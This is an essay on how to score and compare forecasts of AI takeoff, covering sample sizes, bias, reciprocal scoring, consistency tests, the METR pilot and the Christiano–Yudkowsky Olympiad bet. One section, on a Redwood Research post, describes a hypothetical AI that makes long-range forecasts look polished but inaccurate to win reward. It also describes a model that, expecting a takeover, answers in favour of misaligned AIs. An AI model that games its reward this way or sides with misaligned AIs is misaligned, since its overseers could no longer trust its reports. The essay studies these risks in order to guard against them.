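Suppose one forecaster gives each of many events a 20% chance and is right, while another gives each of them 10%. Whenever an event happens, the likelihood ratio favors the 20% forecaster by 2. Whenever one doesn't, the ratio is 0.8/0.9, slightly in favor of the 10% forecaster. The average gain per event, in logarithms, is

0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) ≈ 0.044

A likelihood ratio of 20, which is fairly strong evidence, has a logarithm of about 3.0. Reaching it takes 3.0/0.044, or about 67 independent events. The number depends heavily on the two probabilities:

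| Correct forecaster says | Other forecaster says | Independent events needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 13 |
| 3% | 20% | 23 |
| 20% | 10% | 67 |
| 2% | 1% | about 765 |

These are averages, so the worse forecaster can still be ahead by luck. After 67 events, the forecaster who wrongly said 10% still has an 11% chance of leading. Serafini and colleagues therefore recommend calculating a confidence interval for the difference between two scores and declaring no winner if there isn't enough data to tell them apart.

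Long-range forecasting offers far fewer events than this. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found only eight questions on the platform with a scorable forecast from five years before they resolved. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* found few public records of scored forecasts made more than about a year ahead. The first takeoff would add only one event, so the only way to collect dozens is to ask about smaller milestones along the way.

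### Why questions about AI count for fewer

The calculation assumes that the events are independent, but a single advance in training methods can raise scores on coding, mathematics and computer use at the same time, and revenue soon afterwards. If *n* questions have an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 67 questions are equivalent to about nine independent ones and a thousand to about ten, so adding more of the same kind soon stops helping.

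Correlation between questions also weakens evidence of bias. In *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, Dillon looked at 41 resolved questions about whether an AI development would happen by a given date. Metaculus forecasts implied that about 17 would happen, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, the chance of 11 or fewer would be about 2.5%, but Dillon considered this figure too low because AI progress probably affects many questions at once. A correlation of 0.1 would raise the chance to roughly one in six.

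Metaculus gives highly correlated questions less weight in its tournaments. This keeps one lucky guess from counting several times, but it doesn't add independent evidence. Questions about different causes, such as chip production, research staff and regulation, would add more of it than ten more questions about test scores.

### Which questions resolve first

Dillon also examined 41 Metaculus questions that asked when something would happen in AI. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than forecast. These seven are a biased sample, because an event that people expect in 2040 can only have happened by now if it came early. The early resolutions therefore don't show that AI progress was faster than forecasters expected. To correct for the bias, Dillon checked how likely forecasters had thought each of the 41 questions was to resolve by the time of the analysis.

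| Forecast chance of having resolved | Questions | Actually resolved |
|---|---|---|
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1 |
| 25–50% | 4 | 1 |
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |

The 11 questions with a chance of at least 25% should have produced about six to eight resolutions, but they produced four. Judging by the full set, forecasters may have expected events too soon, though the resolved questions alone suggest they expected them too late. Dillon put little weight on this because the sample was small and one of the open questions perhaps should have resolved already.

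Taggart and colleagues showed the same bias in a simulation where the right answer was known. Five imaginary forecasters predicted when each of 10,000 products would fail. The best gave correct probabilities, and another had the same information but predicted failures too early. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. When the researchers scored only those products, the forecaster with the early bias came first, with an average CRPS of 0.24 months against 0.32 for the best forecaster. When they scored all the products with a six-month cutoff, the best forecaster came first, with 0.23 against 0.28.

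The choice of cutoff still affected how the less accurate forecasters ranked. A well-informed forecaster who predicted failures too late scored better than a less informed but unbiased one at the six-month cutoff, but worse at the twelve-month cutoff. A ranking of takeoff forecasters made in 2027 could therefore change by 2030, even if everyone used a proper score throughout.

Checking forecasts only after something dramatic happens also introduces a bias. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) points out that if the public examines forecasts only after disasters, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy. Likewise, if people look up old AI forecasts only once takeoff has begun, the forecasters who predicted it every year will look best. To avoid this, someone has to record all forecasts and score them on a fixed schedule.

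Questions that can close early need similar care. Metaculus gives the example of whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve "yes" at any time but can't resolve "no" until 2030. The platform averages each person's score over the time their forecasts were in place, so it has to decide how to count the time after an early "yes".

Averaging a forecaster's scores only over the time a question was open can reward them for overstating the chance of an event. Suppose a forecaster on a two-year question thinks there is a 30% chance that the event will happen at the end of the first year, a 20% chance at the end of the second, and a 50% chance that it won't happen. Their honest forecast during the first year is 50%. But an early "yes" gives that year's forecast full weight, while any other result gives it half, so they get the best expected logarithmic score by stating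 62%. Metaculus prevents this by continuing the average to the scheduled closing date, with scores of zero after the event. This also means that people who correctly predict an early event can get surprisingly small scores.

### Milestones and tests that change

No scoring rule helps if people can't agree on whether the event has happened. Sempere reports that a fellow forecaster knew of at least five definitions of human-level AGI. Small differences in wording can shift forecasts by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A forecaster who doesn't specify which they mean could claim success at any point in those 69 years.

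When Metaculus can't settle a question fairly, it leaves the forecasts unscored. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, this happened to a question about when a fusion reactor would reach "ignition", because the definition varied between researchers and fusion methods. The platform also cancels questions that could realistically resolve only as "yes" or not at all, since these reward people for overstating the chance of "yes". A question about whether any company has secretly begun recursive self-improvement could have this problem, because a leak might prove that one had, but outsiders could hardly prove that none had.

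Sarma and colleagues note that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of the benchmark's release, so a five-year question about one may stop being useful before it closes. If a data source changes its methods substantially, Metaculus looks for figures based on the old method or a similar source, and cancels the question if it finds neither. Some questions about milestones fail to resolve for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities. Dillon found cases where nobody seemed to have attempted the task, and one where a system met the technical requirements but its makers had not submitted the result to a journal, which the question also required.

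Cancelling questions can bias the scores that remain. The method of Jonkers and colleagues assumes that, after accounting for known differences between cases, the time when observation stops is unrelated to when the event would have happened. This is doubtful for AI benchmarks, because fast progress is one reason tests become obsolete. If organisers cancel questions whenever AI outgrows a test, they discard many of the cases where progress was fastest, and people who predicted slow progress look better than they should. Question writers can reduce the problem by naming a replacement test in advance. For its most important questions, Metaculus sometimes appoints a person or panel to decide the outcome.

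### Dates without probabilities

Many public forecasts consist of a single date, such as "AGI by 2030". Whether such a date can be scored depends on what it represents. Taggart and colleagues prove that a median can be scored fairly while the event is still open. The penalty is half the gap between the predicted and actual dates, with any date after the cutoff counted as the cutoff. If the event hasn't happened by the end of 2026, medians of 2028 and 2060 both have a penalty of zero, so the score can't distinguish them. If it still hasn't happened by the end of 2030, a median of the end of 2028 has a penalty of one year, and a median of 2060 still has none.

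The average date in a forecast can't be scored fairly before the event happens. Two people could give the event the same probability for every year up to 2030 but have average dates decades apart, because one of them thinks it could take centuries if it doesn't come soon. Nothing that happens before 2030 could show whose average was better.

The single most likely date is even harder to score, because on a continuous timeline no scoring rule can reward people for stating it honestly, even after the event. Scoring the most likely calendar year is possible, but the result is only a hit or a miss. *AI 2027* has this problem because it treated 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, not the median. If AGI doesn't arrive that year, a forecaster who gave 2027 a 15% chance will have made a much smaller error than one who gave it 60%, but the title alone doesn't show what probability 2027 was given.

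Forecasters can make their forecasts scorable sooner by publishing a few numbers besides the median. Someone with a median of 2035 might add a 10% chance that the event happens by 2028 and a 20% chance that it never does. The 10% estimate could then be scored in 2028, seven years before the median.

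## Can forecasts be judged when no outcome is available?

Without an outcome, evaluators can judge forecasts only partly. They can compare them with other people's forecasts, check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other, or look at how those probabilities change over time. These checks expose carelessness and contradictions, but they can't reliably detect a mistake that all the forecasters share, which is a serious limitation for an event as unprecedented as takeoff.

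### Predicting what other forecasters will say

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed a method for judging forecasts on questions that nobody can resolve in time, or ever. The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records, divide them into two separate teams, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median, so payment doesn't depend on the outcome being known. Suppose one team's median for takeoff by 2035 is 30%. A member of the other team who said 40% gets a penalty of 0.01 (the squared gap), and one who said 10% gets 0.04.

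The method relies on accuracy being the natural thing for forecasters to coordinate on. As Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains, forecasters who expect the others to aim for the truth should do the same. But they could also coordinate on something else. In an example by Karger and colleagues, three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Each outcome is stable, because anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. If everyone knows that at least one of them always does the careful modelling, and if careful modelling leads them all to the same number, then only that answer is stable.

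In June 2021, the researchers tested reciprocal scoring by asking 1,284 people ten questions about the end of that month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group could win prizes for accuracy, a second could win them for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third could win them only by lottery. The first two groups' central estimates were about equally accurate and clearly better than the third's. When the researchers scored the full range of each forecast, the people rewarded for accuracy did slightly better than those rewarded for matching the panel. So reciprocal scoring can motivate people nearly as well as scoring against actual outcomes, at least on questions a few weeks ahead that the panel could answer well.

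A second experiment, in August 2020, used two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters each. They predicted US deaths from COVID-19 and how 13 policies would change the number. The teams had no contact with each other but ranked the policies very similarly (a correlation of 0.83). This agreement did not show that their forecasts of deaths were accurate. Their combined median was 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the actual number was almost 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, and the country had recorded almost 317,000 by the end of September.

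Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios as well in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. This could reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, someone who privately gave AI a 30% chance of the Olympiad gold-medal result it later achieved would have scored best on closeness to the superforecasters' forecast by saying about 2%.

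Forecasters also have a reason to ignore anything the other team doesn't know. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. Large teams can therefore help with an obscure article, but not with a laboratory's internal records, which none of the 50 can see.

### Bayesian truth serum and peer prediction

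Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, doesn't require a panel of proven skill. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. An answer *k* then earns

ln(*x*ₖ / *y*ₖ)

where *x*ₖ is the share of people who gave it and *y*ₖ is the geometric average of the shares that people predicted. An answer therefore scores well if it is more common than the group expected. Respondents earn a second score for predicting the shares accurately.

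Suppose 30% of a large group answer "yes" when asked whether AI will do most AI research by 2030, and the rest answer "no". Those who answer "yes" predict that 40% of the group will do so, while the others predict 15%. The geometric average of the predicted shares is 20.1% for "yes" and 76.6% for "no". The score for answering "yes" is ln(0.30/0.201), or about 0.40, and the score for answering "no" is ln(0.70/0.766), or about −0.09.

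The scoring rewards honesty because a person's own opinion is evidence about what others think. People who believe "yes" reasonably expect more "yes" answers than the rest of the group does, so they expect their true opinion to be more common than the group predicts. This argument assumes that everyone would draw the same conclusions from the same information, which is doubtful for takeoff because people start from very different probabilities.

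The same scoring can sometimes identify a correct answer that most people miss. Many people wrongly believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect almost everyone to agree. Those who know it is Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered, so the correct answer is more common than the group predicts. This works only if some of the group already know the answer.

A related method, peer prediction, converts each person's report into a forecast of someone else's. Suppose two experts separately test whether an AI can run a research project alone. The organiser knows that the second expert has an 80% chance of finding that it can if the first does, and a 40% chance if the first finds that it can't. A report of "yes" therefore counts as an 80% forecast that the other expert will say "yes". With the squared penalty, an expert who found "yes" expects a penalty of 0.16 for reporting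 it honestly and 0.32 for lying, provided the other expert is honest. But if both always say "yes" whatever they find, each receives a penalty of only 0.04. The organiser also has to know the 80% and the 40% beforehand, and there is no data from which to estimate them for an event without precedent.

Reciprocal scoring and peer prediction reward forecasters for repeating a mistake that the whole group shares. Bayesian truth serum rewards them for reporting it honestly, which at least shows what they believe. Shared mistakes are likely in forecasts of takeoff because so many of these forecasts rely on the same few measurements. These methods are more useful for finding out what informed people think than whether they are right.

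### Probabilities that contradict each other

A consistency check needs only one forecaster. Suppose someone gives takeoff a 30% chance of starting by the end of 2028, a 25% chance of starting in 2029 or 2030, and a 45% chance of starting by the end of 2030. The last figure should be 55%, the sum of the first two. At prices matching these probabilities, a bettor can sell the forecaster $1 bets on the first two periods for a total of $0.55 and buy a $1 bet on the whole period from the forecaster for $0.45. The bettor keeps the $0.10 difference whether or not takeoff starts by the end of 2030, because the two $1 payouts cancel if it does and no bet pays out if it doesn't.

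Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. In the 1930s, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no Dutch book can be made against it. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence as the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. In the example, the three bets have a total stake of $3, so the guaranteed profit is about 3.3 cents per dollar.

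The main weakness of testing forecasts for coherence is that coherent probabilities can still be completely wrong. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a person who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. Someone who is 100% certain that takeoff will happen in March 2027 would also pass, as long as their other answers were consistent with that.

Human forecasts of advanced AI sometimes fail even simple consistency checks. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave very different timelines depending on whether they were asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or for the year in which it would reach a given probability. Both questions concern the same distribution, so the answers should have matched.

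### Consistency tests on AI forecasters

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked eight language models sets of related questions and used ten checks to test whether the answers were consistent. One check required the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 100%. On more than half of the questions, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, made errors at least as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite.

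More consistent models also tended to be more accurate, though the strength of the relationship depended heavily on the check. The relationship was strongest for the check on conditional probabilities, which requires that the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, equal the chance of both. On questions from forecasting platforms, violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the models' Brier scores. For the check on opposites, the correlation was 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on questions written from news articles. All ten checks together gave correlations between 0.49 and 0.85, compared with 0.38 to 0.55 for the models' error rates on MMLU, the set of exam questions. Much of the relationship may exist because better models do better at everything.

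Paleka and colleagues tested whether making a model's forecasts more consistent would also make them more accurate. They adjusted the model's answers until no bettor could profit from contradictions between them. The model became more consistent on the checks they corrected for, but not reliably on others, and its accuracy didn't reliably improve. They also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, so that others could compare forecasters years before the answers were known.

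*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) had more success by training a second model to read the first model's reasoning on a group of related questions and reconcile the answers. Contradictions fell by 82% to 90%, and the Brier score improved by 9.3%. When the researchers withheld the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%. Moving the probabilities to the nearest consistent set removed every contradiction but improved the score by only 2.8%. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from combining the evidence behind the answers.

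Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on the next day's share price movements. The guaranteed profit from betting against a model's forecasts ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked for the most coherent model to 20 cents for the least coherent, while Brier scores differed by only about 10%. Irrelevant remarks could increase the most coherent model's incoherence about tenfold, and even mentioning that the user's phone battery was at 70% increased it. Asking that model about all the related events at once removed nearly all the incoherence.

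They also asked for forecasts of a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead. The guaranteed profit was 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar, three to four times as high as with the standard question about the next day. It was no higher at ten years than at two. Nobody can yet know how accurate these forecasts are, but the measurement shows that, at least for share prices, their contradictions don't keep growing as the forecasts look further ahead.

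### Probabilities that move without learning

A forecaster's probabilities should also be consistent over time. Someone who expects their forecast next month to be 60% on average has reason to say 60% today. News can move the forecast up or down, but a rational forecaster expects the average change to be zero. Statisticians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive a test from this property. They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50%, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in *p*. When a forecast changes from *p* to *p*′, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

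(*p*′ − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *p*′(1 − *p*′)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p*′)

A rational forecaster's expected *p*′ equals *p*, so the right-hand side is zero on average. Expected movement must equal the expected fall in uncertainty.

Suppose a forecaster's probability of takeoff by 2030 goes from 50% to 70%, back to 50%, up to 70% and down to 50% again. Each change adds 0.2², or 0.04, to the forecast's movement, for a total of 0.16. Uncertainty is 0.25 at both the start and the end, so the forecaster is no more certain after the four changes than before. If this happened on question after question, forecasts of 70% would predictably fall, and the forecaster should have given a lower number.

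One such sequence proves very little, because good evidence can point first one way and then the other. For a question that starts at 50% and eventually resolves, Augenblick and Rabin show that a rational forecaster's total movement exceeds about 2.07 less than 5% of the time. Reaching that limit would take 52 swings between 50% and 70%. The test works better on many questions at once. Across nearly 300 geopolitical questions and more than three thousand forecasters, movement was 20% larger than the fall in uncertainty. Overreacting to news or forgetting earlier evidence would produce too much movement, while clinging to a first opinion would produce too little.

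Language models also have trouble updating. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) concludes that they tend to treat news as background instead of as evidence that should change a probability. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that models violated the martingale property even on simple artificial data.

A forecaster can pass this test and still be wrong or uninformative. For example, someone who says 50% until the day the question resolves will pass the test because their movement and the fall in uncertainty are both exactly 0.25.

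### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts often enough for people to ask whether it overreacts. When *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2028, and Lifland's for a superhuman coder was 2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the later medians for an Automated Coder:

| | December 2025 model | April 2026 update |
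|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |

In April, their medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive work also moved earlier by about a year and a half. In August, the team described its timelines as slightly shorter again. In November, Lifland and his colleagues all considered it likely that AI would be able to take over AI research in 2027. If "likely" means more than 50%, their medians for that milestone are now no later than the end of 2027. Their medians for an Automated Coder can't be later than that, since an AI that can take over the research can also do its coding.

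The movement test applies only to probabilities, so it does not cover Kokotajlo's dates, even though they moved later and then earlier again, much like the probability that went from 50% to 70% and back. The dates are also for different milestones. A small change in probability can move a median date by years. Suppose someone gives an event a 49% chance of happening by the end of 2028 and adds one percentage point for each year after that. The median is the end of 2029. If the 49% drops to 45%, the median moves to the end of 2033.

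Medians can also drift predictably without any error. If an event has a constant 10% chance of happening each year, the median is always between six and seven years away, so it moves a year later with every year that passes without it. Augenblick and Rabin prove a similar result for expected values. Unless we know how uncertain the forecaster was, we can't call any sequence of expected values irrational, however erratic it is.

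A fairer test compares probabilities for the same date. In December 2025, Lifland gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, which suggests roughly 15% by the end of 2027. By November 2026, that probability had apparently risen above 50%. A rational forecaster who starts at 15% can reach 50% at most 30% of the time, because otherwise their later probabilities would average more than 15%. The rise is therefore somewhat surprising, but it is far from proof of overreaction, especially after the unexpected results from Anthropic. Part of the rise may also come from the project's switch in August to forecasts that assume full-speed development.

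Some of the earlier changes came from correcting the model, not from news about AI. A rational forecaster should allow for such corrections in advance if they tend to go in one direction. Lifland did this by setting his median at 2030, later than the model's December 2028. After the corrections, he thought 2030 looked more accurate.

The project could make its revisions much easier to judge by publishing, in every update, the probability of an Automated Coder by the end of 2027, 2028 and 2030. Readers could then add up the movement in each probability and compare it with the fall in uncertainty. Because the forecasters use much of the same evidence for every date, readers would still need many updates to distinguish overreaction from a run of surprising news.

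### Long-range forecasts by AI systems

AI systems may eventually make many long-range forecasts themselves. Developers can train a model to forecast by rewarding it when its predictions come true, and this seems to make its forecasts more consistent as well as more accurate. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study in which such training reduced contradictions between forecasts, although the researchers had not trained for that. But the model gets quick feedback only on questions that resolve quickly, and long-range forecasts can be consistent and still be wrong.

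In *Recursive forecasting*, a post for Redwood Research, Arun explains why a model's accuracy on short-range forecasts might not extend to longer-range ones. In a hypothetical example, a model in 2032 makes excellent forecasts up to a month ahead. Its three-month forecasts look even more polished but are worse than its ability would suggest. During training, developers checked the short-range forecasts against events but graded the longer-range ones on how good they looked. A model that optimizes only for its immediate reward would learn to make the short-range forecasts accurate and the longer-range ones impressive.

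Arun's remedy is to divide a long forecast into short ones. Suppose the question is whether a candidate will win an election on 7 November. In August, the model predicts its September forecast, in September its October forecast, and in October the result. Each forecast is scored against the next, and the last is scored against the result. If the three forecasts are 60%, 66% and 70% and the candidate wins, the squared penalties are 0.0036, 0.0016 and 0.09. Each penalty can be calculated within about a month of the forecast. The training target is the martingale property, which means that a rational forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might give next month.

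The chain must end with a real outcome. Without one, the model could give any number as long as its later answers agreed with it, like the three forecasters who all said zero. Bias can also build up along the chain. If the model adds two percentage points of optimism at each of twelve monthly steps, the first forecast could be 24 points too high. Arun expects training to correct this because each step produces a visible error, but presents the method as a proposal and reports no experiments.

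The model also has to believe that the developers will give the later rewards, and its forecasts must not change the outcome. Arun imagines several AI companies asking a model whether their competitors will stay cautious. The model predicts that the competitors will speed up, so each company speeds up, and the forecast comes true because the companies believed it.

The method's most serious limit for takeoff forecasts is that people must control the rewards until the question resolves. If the model predicts that misaligned AIs will take over before then, it may give the answers it predicts those AIs will reward. Arun therefore recommends the method mainly for questions that will resolve well before any takeover. To forecast the takeover itself, developers would have to ask about earlier warning signs, such as the first failures of measures meant to control AI systems.

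## Can conditional forecasts, early indicators and bets separate the competing views?

Conditional forecasts, early indicators and bets can separate the competing views only if people who hold those views assign different probabilities to some event before takeoff, and if the outcome of that event should change the probability of takeoff. Few questions meet both conditions. People who disagree about takeoff mostly expect the same things in the next year or two. Their disagreements are often about what an event would lead to, and they may still disagree about that after the event happens.

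### How much an indicator is worth

Let *s* be the chance that some earlier event happens, *p*₁ the probability of takeoff if it does, and *p*₀ the probability if it doesn't. Learning the outcome lowers a forecaster's expected Brier penalty on the takeoff question by

*s*(1 − *s*)(*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

The event is therefore most useful if both outcomes are fairly likely and would lead to very different forecasts. The table compares three invented indicators for someone who gives takeoff by 2030 a 30% chance and so has an expected penalty of 0.21.

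| Indicator | Chance if takeoff is coming | Chance if it isn't | Takeoff forecast after "yes" | Takeoff forecast after "no" | Fall in expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes a coding test that nearly everyone expects it to pass | 98% | 90% | 32% | 8% | 2% |
| A leading company replaces its whole research staff with AI next year | 10% | 0.5% | 90% | 28% | 6% |
| AI matches researchers on month-long projects | 80% | 30% | 53% | 11% | 21% |

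Replacing the research staff would be by far the strongest evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 20. But it probably won't happen whether or not takeoff is coming, so a forecaster should expect to learn little from watching for it. The forecaster should expect to learn more than three times as much from watching for the month-long projects, even though their likelihood ratio is only 2.7.

An indicator can be valuable to each of two people without settling their disagreement. Two people might both give takeoff a 50% chance if an event happens and 5% if it doesn't, while one thinks the event is 80% likely and the other 20%. Their forecasts of takeoff are then 41% and 14%, and they will agree completely once they learn whether the event happened. But if they agreed on the event's probability and disagreed about *p*₁ and *p*₀, learning the outcome would leave them as far apart as their conditional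 forecasts for that outcome.

Interviews with AI researchers suggest that much of the disagreement is of the second kind. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger spoke to 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI becomes very good at coding, then at parts of machine learning research, and finally does the research alone. Their predictions diverged after that point, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Both sides expect AI to get better at coding, so better coding results are a poor test of which side is right.

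Outsiders may also have the least information at the stage where the competing views predict different things. Of the 20 interviewees with a clear opinion, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. The sample probably leans towards people who take automation seriously, since only 25 of the 182 invited researchers took part and ten of those came through personal contacts and recommendations.

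### The METR pilot

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried the method by asking 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to speed up threefold, and how their answers would change if AI reached various research abilities by 2027.

The organisers defined a threefold acceleration as a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grows by at least the same factor as in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. For example, if effective compute had grown tenfold a year over those six years, or a millionfold in total, it would now have to grow a thousandfold a year. The growth in effective compute between two models is the factor by which a team would have had to increase computing power to match the later model with the earlier model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt them. No single test covers models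 so far apart in ability, so the definition relies on an imaginary panel of experts who compare the models' economic value.

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI does better than human researchers on open-ended month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Extreme social events (four questions) | Over 18% on each | Under 0.5% on each |

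The experts and superforecasters both thought that methods applied after a model's main training were the most likely source of acceleration, and that a much faster build-up of physical computing power was unlikely. Neither group would change its forecasts much if AI beat humans on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, because many participants already expected that by 2027. They disagreed more about what would follow if a panel of experts reached a consensus that AI can replace human researchers. The participating experts thought this would make a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

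METR concluded that seeing whether AI can compete with people on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. The medians support this only for the case where AI succeeds. A person's overall forecast has to equal the average of their two conditional forecasts, weighted by the chance of each outcome. If the median superforecaster gave AI a 30% chance of success, forecasts of 8% overall and 18% after success imply about 4% after failure. The median expert's forecast would fall only from 20% to 19.8%, so failure would widen the gap between the groups from 12 points to about 16. This calculation is rough, because the rule need not hold for a group's medians even when it holds for every member. But it raises the possibility that the experts' forecasts depended very little on this indicator.

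The groups were much further apart on social effects, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. Both groups raised their probabilities by similar factors when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but this did not close the gap, because tripling takes 18% to 54% but 0.4% to only 1.2%. The two groups were also partly answering different questions. In their written reasons, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform energy use. The superforecasters were split on whether it meant AGI, and expected physical obstacles and human intervention to prevent such extremes.

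With eight experts, the median is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth answers, so one person's change of mind can move it. On several questions, participants' answers differed by orders of magnitude. METR described the results as suggestive only and did not consider its experts representative of the field; one of the eight had a doctorate in computer science. The superforecasters' low figures should also carry somewhat less weight, because other superforecasters greatly underestimated language models in the 2022 tournament.

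By late 2026, AI had met the intent of some of the pilot's conditions, but not clearly their exact wording. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes an AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 88 hours, a harder task than any a human team would expect to finish in a month. But the pilot's condition was about open-ended projects, and that problem had an exact definition of a solution. Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, so people were still leading most of it. Experts were also far from a consensus that AI could replace researchers.

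METR measured an acceleration at Anthropic to about twice the earlier pace on well-scoped tasks, but even that would not meet the pilot's definition unless progress sped up further. The last two-year period that can count begins at the start of 2027. If 2027 saw two years' worth of progress at the 2018–2024 rate, 2028 would need four years' worth to meet the definition.

### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the Mathematical Olympiad

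The longest-running attempt to find a question that separates the competing views is between Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has argued for decades that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Christiano's criterion for slow takeoff, which AI Impacts quotes in full, is that world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown.

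Christiano expected growth like that because an AI that is very good at research should come after one that is fairly good at it, and companies would put the weaker one to use. Once AI had doubled the speed of research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. Yudkowsky expected the economy to grow at about 5% a year until an AI ended human civilisation, with no period of rapid growth first. He pointed out that human brains differ little in design from those of chimpanzees, yet only humans build nuclear reactors. He also compared self-improvement to a reactor, which behaves very differently when each neutron leads to 1.001 new ones instead of 0.999. He thought regulation would keep weaker AI from transforming the economy before then. Christiano answered that evolution was not trying to make apes useful, whereas companies try to make every AI system useful, so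 AI should become more useful gradually.

The criterion doesn't quite measure what this disagreement is about. A reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast* models world output as human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the economy's first one-year doubling begins when AI output equals human output. By then the economy has already doubled over the previous four years, so takeoff counts as slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the one-year doubling begins when AI output is only about an eighth of human output. If human output grows 3% a year, the economy will have expanded by only about a quarter over the previous four years, so takeoff counts as fast, even though AI output grew at a constant rate.

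In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to turn their disagreement into bets, but found it very hard. Yudkowsky expected business as usual until a sudden end and Christiano expected smooth growth throughout, but both forecast the next few years by extending straight lines. Christiano offered to bet on trend breaks, on spending and on where AI profits would come from. They exchanged guesses about the revenue of machine translation, romantic chatbots and self-driving cars without settling on a wager. Yudkowsky named three things that seemed likelier in Christiano's world than in his own: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion spent on training one model, and the economy doubling over four years. Christiano didn't expect the first at all, or the second until after the dangerous period, so only the doubling remained as a possible bet.

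Christiano and Yudkowsky found one disagreement that would resolve within four years. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. They staked their credibility rather than money. Christiano also wrote beforehand that if an AI won gold, he would perhaps raise his probability of a hard (very fast) takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

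If gold had an 8% chance and would raise his probability of hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, a failure to win gold should have lowered it to about 28%. By the formula above, the Olympiad could be expected to remove less than 2% of his uncertainty about hard takeoff. He acknowledged that the bet mostly tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in. It had little bearing on whether progress is smooth in areas with heavy investment, since few people had invested in automated theorem proving and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate.

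In July 2025, OpenAI and Google reported gold-medal results at the International Math Olympiad. The terms left some room for argument. The original challenge required a publicly released model, and a note on the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* records confusion over whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of that year. Christiano still confirmed that the market should resolve as "yes".

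Yudkowsky had given the gold a probability of 16% and Christiano 8%, so the result favoured Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of 2. Someone who had trusted both men equally should then have moved to 67% for Yudkowsky, or less if they doubted that a few hours' thought about Olympiad problems represented either man's view of AI. Had there been no gold, the ratio would have been 1.1 in Christiano's favour. The result also favoured a commenter who had said 30% over Yudkowsky, by nearly as much as it favoured Yudkowsky over Christiano. It counted far more heavily against the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament than against Christiano. After the result, one reader of the original post said they had lost track of what the disagreement was about.

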